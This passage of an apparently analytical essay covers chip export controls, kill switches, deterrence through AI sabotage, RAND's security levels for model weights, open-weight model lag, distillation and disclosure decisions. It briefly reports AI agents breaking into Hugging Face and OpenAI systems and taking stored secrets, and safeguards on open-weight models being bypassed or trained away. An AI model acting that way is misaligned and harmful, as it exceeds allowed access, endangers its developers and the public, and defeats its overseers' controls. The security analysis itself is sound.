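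The committee voted a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators planned to attach the bill and two related ones to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The plan gained support in November after a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the plan needed from individual lawmakers (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress still had to vote on the final text. The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65 per cent (*The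 Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The two related bills take advantage of the chip industry's concentration in a few companies and don't require any device in the chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. In May the Senate also passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report smuggling (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). This may be the cheapest measure of all, and it adds nothing to the chips that an attacker could hack.

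In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

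Nvidia then provided better evidence on 30 November, when it announced a larger programme for complying with export controls. The programme will require newer cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Checking the location of a cooperative customer's chips is evidently feasible. A smuggler can disconnect the chips, but a chip that stops replying gives an inspector a reason to visit.

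### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia had argued against built-in controls in the summer of 2025. China's cyber regulator had questioned the company about "serious security issues" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips. Within a week Nvidia denied the claim in a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, which it published in English and Chinese.

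Nvidia's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that nobody should add such features. Medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars all use Nvidia's chips, and in Nvidia's view a built-in switch would be a single point of failure in all of them and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

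This objection is serious for remote disabling. Suppose an attacker would have to spend $1 million to disrupt each of 1,000 data centres separately. Disrupting them all would cost $1 billion, which only a state or a very large company could pay. If one secret key could shut down every chip, and stealing it cost $5 million, the same harm would become 200 times cheaper. The protection would then have created the kind of cheap route to harm that the symmetry claim predicts. The danger follows from the protection's design, so nobody needs to infer it from the protection's low price.

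The objection is weaker against location checks. If a chip can only report its location, a thief who exploits that function could learn where the chip is but could not control it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even this requirement would make chips less secure. Any added code can contain flaws, but the damage from a flaw depends on what else the code can reach, and engineers can keep a program that answers timed messages separate from the customer's work. The record of locations would also need protection, since it would show where a country keeps its computing power.

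Nvidia has shifted its position somewhat since then. In 2025 it accepted monitoring software if customers controlled it and had agreed to it. Some customers now have to accept such software to get the chips, though they still know about it and it isn't a kill switch.

### Two replies and the Clipper chip

Supporters of location checks reply that they don't want a kill switch either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the Act "explicitly forbids" one. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. The clause answers the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to build a kill switch, but not the worry that a channel for checking chips could later be used to control them.

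Another reply is to divide control among several parties, an idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss for preventing risky training runs. Suppose three organisations each hold a key and any two must agree before a chip shuts down. If an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

This is about a seventh of the risk with a single key. The figure is too low if all three organisations use the same security software, because one flaw could expose every key. Dividing the keys also doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip that lets an attacker shut it down without the keys.

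The US government tried a version of this with the Clipper chip, announced in 1993, which encrypted telephone calls but let the police decode them with legal authorisation. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. The chip tested whether a call's identifying data was genuine, but in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that the test was so short that a user could find false data that passed it by trial and error. The call would then still be encrypted, but the police could not decode it. Few people bought devices containing the chip, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

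The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let users escape the control but didn't let strangers listen to their calls, so it doesn't prove Nvidia's claim that built-in access helps attackers. It is still a bad precedent for compute governance, because the owner of a device has plenty of time to defeat whatever is inside it, and the owner of a smuggled AI chip has a strong motive to do so. The Clipper chip's poor sales are just as relevant, since China has shown the same distrust by questioning Nvidia about features that the company says its chips don't have.

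Too few people used Clipper for us to learn whether thieves would steal the keys. A closer test came in 2004 and 2005, when intruders secretly activated the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. Suspicion fell on a foreign intelligence agency, so the case supports Nvidia's warning about hostile states more than a fear of small teams.

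### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Nvidia treats a single point of failure as a flaw. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the ease of disrupting AI projects can keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the argument has four steps:

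- A state that built superintelligence first might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Its rivals could accept neither.
- The projects need large data centres, which are hard to hide and much easier to disrupt than to build.
- Rivals would therefore disrupt any project that seemed close to giving one state dominance.
- States that expect this will not attempt such a project.

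They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear which projects would provoke a response and to build large data centres away from cities.

People disagree about whether this fragility is good partly because they fear different things. Someone who mainly fears a rival's uncontrolled AI sees a data centre that others can stop as a safeguard. A hospital administrator whose records system runs in the same building sees the risk of an outage. They agree on how easily somebody could disrupt the building, but disagree about how likely its owner is to do something terrible and who would do the disrupting.

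If vulnerability keeps the peace, a state that makes its data centres impossible to disrupt puts that peace at risk. Cold War strategists had the same worry about missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972. But companies have good reason to protect their data centres from criminals, and it would be hard to build one that resists every small actor but that a rival state could still disrupt.

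Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on the stakes. Let V be what a state expects to gain by succeeding, C what it loses if rivals stop it, and q the chance that they do. Going ahead is worthwhile when (1 − q) × V > q × C, so the threat works only if

q > V / (V + C)

In nuclear deterrence, the loss C is the destruction of the country. If C is ten times the gain V, a chance of retaliation just above 9 per cent is enough to deter an attack. A disrupted AI project may lose only money and time. If V is then ten times C, rivals need a better than 91 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter it. This kind of threat therefore deters less as superintelligence looks more valuable.

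Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because states can't see each other's progress clearly, haven't agreed on a line that projects must not cross, and can't be sure that sabotage would do more than delay a project. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that counting chips can miss an advance in algorithms, so a state might overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) by arguing that the alternatives were worse, which may be true but doesn't raise q.

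Small actors could also undermine deterrence, which needs an identifiable opponent who can say what it wants and stop when it gets it. If a small team could disrupt a data centre, it could attack projects that no state objected to, and the victim might blame a rival government. MAIM is stable only if disruption is easy for a few states and hard for everyone else, so it depends on the symmetry claim being false here.

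### Who gains from concentration

When an industry depends on a few suppliers, anything that happens to one of them has a larger effect, including accidents. An earthquake that closed TSMC's factories would interrupt most of the world's supply of advanced chips. In Manheim's terms, an industry that needs every one of its suppliers is fragile even if nobody is trying to damage it.

A government with authority over a supplier has more leverage to act deliberately than someone without it. The government can openly stop sales to one customer, keep supplying a hospital, reverse its decision next year and rely on courts to enforce its orders. Someone without that authority can at most interrupt the supply, which would hurt friends and enemies alike and give everybody a reason to respond. An interruption would do enormous economic damage, but existing chips would keep working, so it wouldn't necessarily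 cause a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

No single government holds all of this authority. The United States has power over Nvidia, but the Netherlands and Japan have power over the companies that make chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act would give America's partners 150 days to align their rules with American ones. The authority also weakens after a sale. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, and Huang told senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

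Location checks would let a government track chips after allowing their sale, at little cost, and someone who stole access to the checks could do little harm. A remote shut-off would also let the government disable those chips, but using it would require a key rather than legal authority. Nobody can steal the legal authority to control chip sales by breaking into a computer, but a small team that obtained the shut-off key would have much the same power over those chips as the government that required the shut-off.

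## Protecting the weights of AI models from theft

Controls on chips can delay someone who wants to train a powerful model, but they do little against a thief who copies an already trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Training a leading AI model costs far more than copying it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The finished weights of a leading model take up a few terabytes, which fit on a hard drive that costs a few hundred dollars. A thief would also have to rent specialised chips to run the model, but RAND estimated that running one costs less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. The main expense of stealing a model is therefore getting access to it, and that expense can't be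 inferred from the training cost, because a company could spend $200 million on a model and then keep a copy on a badly protected server.

### RAND's attacks and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal model weights. These range from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The researchers included most of them because they found evidence that someone had used that kind of attack successfully on a real system. They also included a few that several experts knew from unpublished cases, and some newer ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work.

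The experts then scored how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each kind of attack against an average technology company. Eight kinds were probably feasible only for state-level attackers. Up to 30 were therefore feasible for at least some criminals, insiders or amateurs, although the experts counted an attack as a success even if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights.

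RAND matched a security level to each class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, and two independent layers of security |
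| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, and four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

RAND called eight measures urgent and thought most of them feasible within about a year. It recommended that companies plan specifically against the theft of weights, keep every copy on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and make them harder to extract through the software that uses them. It also recommended programmes against insider threats, several layers of defence, and hiring outside specialists to attack the system as a real adversary would. The eighth and hardest measure is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it.

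### What has happened since

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls with the release of Claude Opus 4. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which takes advantage of the weights' size:

time needed to copy = size of the weights / permitted rate

Copying three terabytes would take about eight hours at 100 megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second it would take 35 days, which gives a security team much longer to notice. Anthropic described its limits as "preliminary". It hopes to lower them until even an attacker who has otherwise broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

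RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and hardly noticeable to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic's adoption of them is some evidence that they are practical, but Anthropic is still lowering its limits, so it hasn't yet shown how tight they can become.

Anthropic aimed its controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for states, roughly RAND's third level. It said it would keep improving protection against more sophisticated insiders. That gap matters because the best-known leaks began with people who already had permission to use a model. In March 2023 somebody put Meta's LLaMA online soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least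 one leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was then among the best in the world, and nobody could undo it.

Intruders can now be a company's own AI systems, not only the people developers normally expect. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and into OpenAI's own systems. The agents accessed hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and digital keys. This access could be a step towards stealing weights, though it is not itself weight theft.

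Public cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, whereas the people who leaked LLaMA wanted others to download it.

### Whether cheap measures show that theft was cheap

Suppose a company gives 1,000 people access to its weights, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63 per cent a year. Cutting access to 30 people lowers that chance to about 3 per cent. A measure can't remove more risk than there was, so if it removes 60 percentage points, the risk was at least 60 per cent before.

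But the result depends entirely on each person's 0.1 per cent chance, which is an invented figure. If that chance were one in a million, the same cut would lower the total risk from 0.1 per cent to 0.003 per cent. Removing people's access costs the same in either case, so we can't infer from its low cost which figure is closer to the truth. The leaks from Meta and Mistral are better evidence, because some people with access did pass models on.

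A limit on outgoing data is similar to a general barrier. Such a limit is possible because weights are large, whether or not anyone can break in, so inventing one is almost no evidence that theft is easy (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A company's failure to adopt cheap measures is more informative. In 2024 RAND found that leading developers had not yet fully implemented the eight urgent ones. That was a sign of neglect, and a company that neglects well-known precautions probably has other gaps too.

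An attacker needs only one of those gaps. Imagine ten independent ways to reach a company's weights, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. Someone who tries them all succeeds about 65 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If the company completely closes one of the ten routes, the chance of theft falls only to about 61 per cent. A measure that affects many routes reduces it much more. Suppose eight of the ten require the thief to send the weights out over the network, and a limit on outgoing data stops nine in ten attempts on each. The chance of theft then falls to about 25 per cent, and roughly three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from the two routes that avoid the network. In RAND's example, an extra, less secure copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

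This is why a cheap measure can be worthwhile without making theft expensive. The attacker's cost depends on the easiest remaining route, so closing one gap may only raise it to the cost of the next easiest route.

RAND's experts disagreed more about access to weights than about most basic precautions. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified, since it would slow research. The measure therefore looks cheaper than it is, because a security budget doesn't include the lost work. RAND suggests reducing this loss by letting researchers use the weights through software that makes copying difficult.

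### The price of the highest level

Securing a model's weights against the most capable states would take a lot of money, time and effort. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from such states, and that developing the necessary measures might take five years. A developer would need specialised hardware, a largely isolated network, extremely trusted suppliers and probably help from national security agencies. Its staff would also have to accept long delays, because security would take priority even over fixing a system customers depend on.

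RAND doesn't estimate the total cost of this, but attackers' budgets give some idea of the resources defenders face. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An advanced state can use the same tools against many targets, so a particular theft may cost it very little extra, but it would be enormously expensive for anyone who had to build those tools from nothing.

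Any assessment of the symmetry claim needs to distinguish states from small actors. Most of RAND's urgent measures are within a company's reach and make theft harder for criminals and insiders. The unsolved problem is mainly how to defend against states, and a state's ability to steal weights doesn't show that a small team could do it. Experts disagree about how well defences would work, even when they agree on the attackers' skills. Their views ranged from thinking the third security level would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top state.

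### How long secrecy helps

Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and modify, so a small actor may not need to steal a model if a similar one is public. The lag between these open-weight models and the best closed ones limits how long a closed model's abilities stay out of general reach.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only closed models available to the public, and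 notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Protecting the weights of those unreleased models delays others' access to their capabilities the longest.

The lag is longer for hacking. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, based on the model GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In the summer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the unusually large jump in ability seen with Claude Mythos Preview in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best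 open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest American models.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Open models could therefore be three months behind on a general index but much further behind in abilities that matter for a catastrophe.

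Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public partly to give defenders time. By September that time had run out, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and the finding that both models can build such exploits doesn't mean they do it equally well. But even six or seven months is short compared with the time repairs take, as the backlog from Project Glasswing showed.

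The free models are also cheap to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A small actor could afford that without stealing any weights. This isn't a complete route to catastrophe, and AISI's tests show some of what is missing. In a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 could complete only part of a 32-step attack, even though nobody was defending the network.

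Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

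### Copying through outputs

Even perfect security for the weights wouldn't prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks. If open-weight developers catch up this way, how far they lag behind closed companies depends partly on how well those companies control access to their models' outputs.

Nobody has settled how much distillation contributes. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. Similar performance is weak evidence of distillation, since two companies can reach the same score independently.

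*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes accusations against Chinese developers from three US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot replied that its Kimi K3 model improved mainly because of its own new architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved further even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This counts against the idea that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying, but copying may still have contributed, since the defences may be imperfect and a developer can use both a new architecture and another company's outputs.

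Distillation is probably not a cheap route for a small actor alone, because it still requires training a capable model. It becomes cheap when a large company distills another company's model and publishes the result, because a small actor can then download the distilled model and benefit from what both companies spent.

### Safeguards that survive release

Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its users or ban them, so any protection has to be in the model itself. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before the planned release. This was a real concession for a company competing on ability, but its value depends on whether users can restore that ability.

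Safeguards that developers add late in training often don't last. AISI reports that people with the weights can often easily reverse training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It also found that safeguards hardly impeded its evaluations of recent open-weight models. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that tests of more durable safeguards can easily make them appear stronger than they are.

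Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than adding safeguards later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with later safeguards could withstand. The filtering didn't noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

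These models were small, and a modest organisation could afford much more retraining than the researchers tried. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody included it with a question. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to repair software includes much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

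## What to publish when a protection reveals a danger

Filtering keeps dangerous text away from a model, but the text is still public because somebody chose to publish it. Researchers face the same choice when they find a protection they can't explain without also explaining the danger. The symmetry claim affects what they should do. If anyone with the same tools could easily have found the protection, attackers can probably find the danger too, and staying silent mostly keeps defenders from learning about it. If finding it took skill or access that attackers lack, staying silent may keep the danger from them.

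### Information hazards and attention hazards

True information can be an information hazard without being detailed. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen a data hazard, but a capable developer may be able to work out the details from a general idea. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for people to try to repeat it.

An attention hazard can exist even when all the information is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker doesn't know which are worth pursuing. Experts who publicly discuss a society's worst weaknesses help him choose, and the better their judgement, the more they help. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to a danger, because people take an interest in what others try to hide. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the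 British government tried to ban it.

A memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, is the best-known evidence that attention hazards are real. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) traces it to two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed that they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. In the memo, addressed to Atif and dated 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make.

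The memo is one man's account of how al-Qaeda got the idea. Pita and Gunaratna think al-Zawahiri may have been referring to a television appearance in 1997, when the US defence secretary held up a bag of sugar to illustrate the danger of anthrax. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead dated al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Both accounts could be true, since the Tokyo attack may also have prompted some of the American warnings.

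The programme that followed was much less alarming than the memo. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain the materials he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The group abandoned its laboratory when American-led forces arrived in late 2001. Al-Qaeda may have got the idea from the warnings, but it didn't get the means from them. An attention hazard is more serious where the means are already cheap.

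### What attackers and defenders can do with the knowledge

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics answered with arguments from software security, such as that attackers would build their own version anyway. Two master's students replicated the model to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that lessons from software would carry over, and set out what the answer depends on in any field:

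- what attackers already know, or would find out without the publication;
- how much the knowledge would help them, given their skills and resources;
- whether defenders can act on it, which requires a solution that works and that people will adopt.

The first two conditions are in tension. A leading state laboratory gains little from a paper it could have produced itself, and a complete novice gains little because he can't use it. Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on the form of publication. An original insight mainly helps experts, while finished code also helps people who couldn't have written it.

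Fields differ most in whether defenders can act. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out its master key. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

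Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing risky AI research does net harm more often than publishing software flaws, because the misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The conclusion is less convincing for research on AI that finds software flaws, because people can fix those flaws.

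### A rule for a single decision

These conditions fit into a simple rule. Let q be the chance that attackers would find the danger anyway, f the share of the resulting harm that publication would let defenders prevent, and u the chance that publication causes harm that would not otherwise have occurred. If the harm would be equally large either way, publishing is better than silence when

q × f > (1 − q) × u

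The left side is the harm that publication prevents, and the right side is the harm it adds. Suppose, with invented values, that f is 0.6 and u is 0.1. If q is 0.057, publication prevents 0.034 units of harm and adds 0.094, so not publishing is better. If q is 0.33, it prevents 0.198 and adds 0.067, so publishing is better. The two sides are equal when q = u / (u + f), which is about 0.14 here.

Both values of q are close to real rediscovery figures. The lower is about the yearly rate that Ablon and Bogart found for a private collection of software flaws, and the higher is a developer's impression of how many valid reports to Samba arrive more than once. These figures are only rough stand-ins for q, because neither measures what attackers find or covers the whole period in which the danger matters.

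The assumption of equal harm can also change the result, since an attack that surprises defenders may do more damage than one they have read about. If it did three times as much, the break-even value of q would fall from 14 to about 5 per cent, and publishing would be slightly better even at q = 0.057. But if f is zero, no value of q can justify publishing on security grounds, because defenders can't use what they learn. The rule also leaves out benefits such as medicines and scientific progress, which Shevlane and Dafoe exclude from their framework too.

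Researchers often also argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument should not count, because if every group reasons this way, they will all publish something each would have preferred to keep quiet. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. On that view, q should cover what attackers could discover for themselves or learn from one another, but not what a less careful colleague might soon publish.

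A discovery that took little effort usually suggests a high q, but q can change quickly. A flaw that only a restricted model can detect may be beyond most attackers today but within their reach six months later, when similar open-weight models appear. In that case, keeping the flaw secret while defenders fix it is better than publishing immediately or never publishing.

### The unilateralist's curse

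So far the rule has assumed that one person decides. Often several people know the same thing, and any of them can publish it. Suppose that publishing would be a mistake, and that 20 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

This is the unilateralist's curse, which also threatens any agreement not to create mirror bacteria. None of the 20 has to be malicious or even careless, and once one of them publishes, the other 19 can't take the information back.

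Consulting others helps a great deal. If each of the 20 first had to persuade one colleague, who also made independent mistakes 5 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong publication would drop to about 5 per cent. It would drop by less if the colleagues had the same training and blind spots. But giving all 20 a veto would let the most anxious person block a useful warning. If each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to it, somebody would block it 64 per cent of the time.

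### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta published an account of how it had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The team meant the work to be protective, hoping that horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine. *Science* put the project's cost at $100,000, about the same as the HAWK search. That February, Gregory Lewis asked in the title of an article whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse (Lewis 2018, *Horsepox synthesis*).

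Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, defended the paper. They argued that talented scientists didn't need it as a blueprint, because earlier publications already described the necessary knowledge, and that the work still required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They pointed to possible benefits for vaccines and cancer treatment, and said they had told the World Health Organization of their interest and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. In their view, attempts to stop a technology always fail in the end, so governments should control its products instead, as Canada does by making it a crime to possess the smallpox virus.

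In the rule's terms, they claimed that q was high for experts and u was low for everyone else. That leaves out the people in between, who could follow a method but not devise it. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox research, as saying the paper contained things "that I wouldn't know how to do". If an expert like Endy learned something from it, others probably could too.

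Other specialists were less worried. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018) saw no major change in the likelihood that somebody would recreate smallpox, although he had been the paper's academic editor and so had a stake in the answer. In *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall expected such work to stay technically challenging even after publication, which would rule out some kinds of attacker. But Epstein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many molecular biologists could carry out the protocol. These specialists disagree about the size of the middle group, which has probably grown. Noyce and Evans reported that gene synthesis had become about 250 times cheaper in ten years.

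Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had a stronger objection, which holds even if the middle group is small. The team could have studied horsepox as a vaccine without publishing how to make the virus. It may not have needed to make the virus at all, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own sample. The team also argued that the experiment was useful because it showed that such a synthesis was possible. Inglesby replied that this reasoning would justify creating almost any new danger to show that it exists.

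The paper had some defensive benefit. Epstein and colleagues record that it led the US government and DNA suppliers to consider how to strengthen screening. But the suppliers needed to know only that somebody had succeeded and roughly what that person had ordered. A short public announcement and a private briefing would have given them most of the benefit at a much lower u.

The reviews that did take place were mainly designed to protect laboratory workers and their neighbours, but the greatest risk here came from the information. The reviews also came late. Inglesby says that the WHO's smallpox committee, on which Evans sat, heard about the work only after Evans had finished it, which seems to conflict with the claim that the team had told the WHO of its interest beforehand. By the time a paper reaches a journal, many people have read it, and only one journal has to accept it for it to be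 published. If ten journals each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing a paper, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 89 per cent. Inglesby therefore wants reviewers to weigh such risks before an experiment starts or receives funding.

### Choices between full publication and silence

Researchers have several options besides publishing everything and saying nothing.

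| Option | What others learn | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone gets the result and the method | Dangers that attackers already know about, or that many scattered defenders must deal with | Nobody can undo it |
| Coordinated disclosure | Those who can repair the danger learn first, and the public later | Dangers that a known group can repair quickly | Somebody else may find the danger during the delay |
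| Managed access | Approved people get the sensitive details | Data that other researchers need for checking the work | Somebody must vet applicants for years, and a copy may leak |
| Proof without details | Everyone learns that the flaw is real | Dangers whose size matters to defenders more than the method | The news helps others to find the method |
| Silence | Nobody outside the group learns anything | Dangers that attackers are unlikely to find and defenders can't reduce | Errors go uncorrected and defenders stay unprepared |

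Each option changes f and u. In the earlier example, with q at 0.057, silence was better than full publication. Suppose coordinated disclosure cuts u from 0.1 to 0.03, because most people install the repair before they hear about the flaw, and lowers f only slightly, to 0.55. Coordinated disclosure then prevents 0.031 units of harm and adds 0.028, so it is slightly better than silence. People who argue only about whether to publish can miss this better option.

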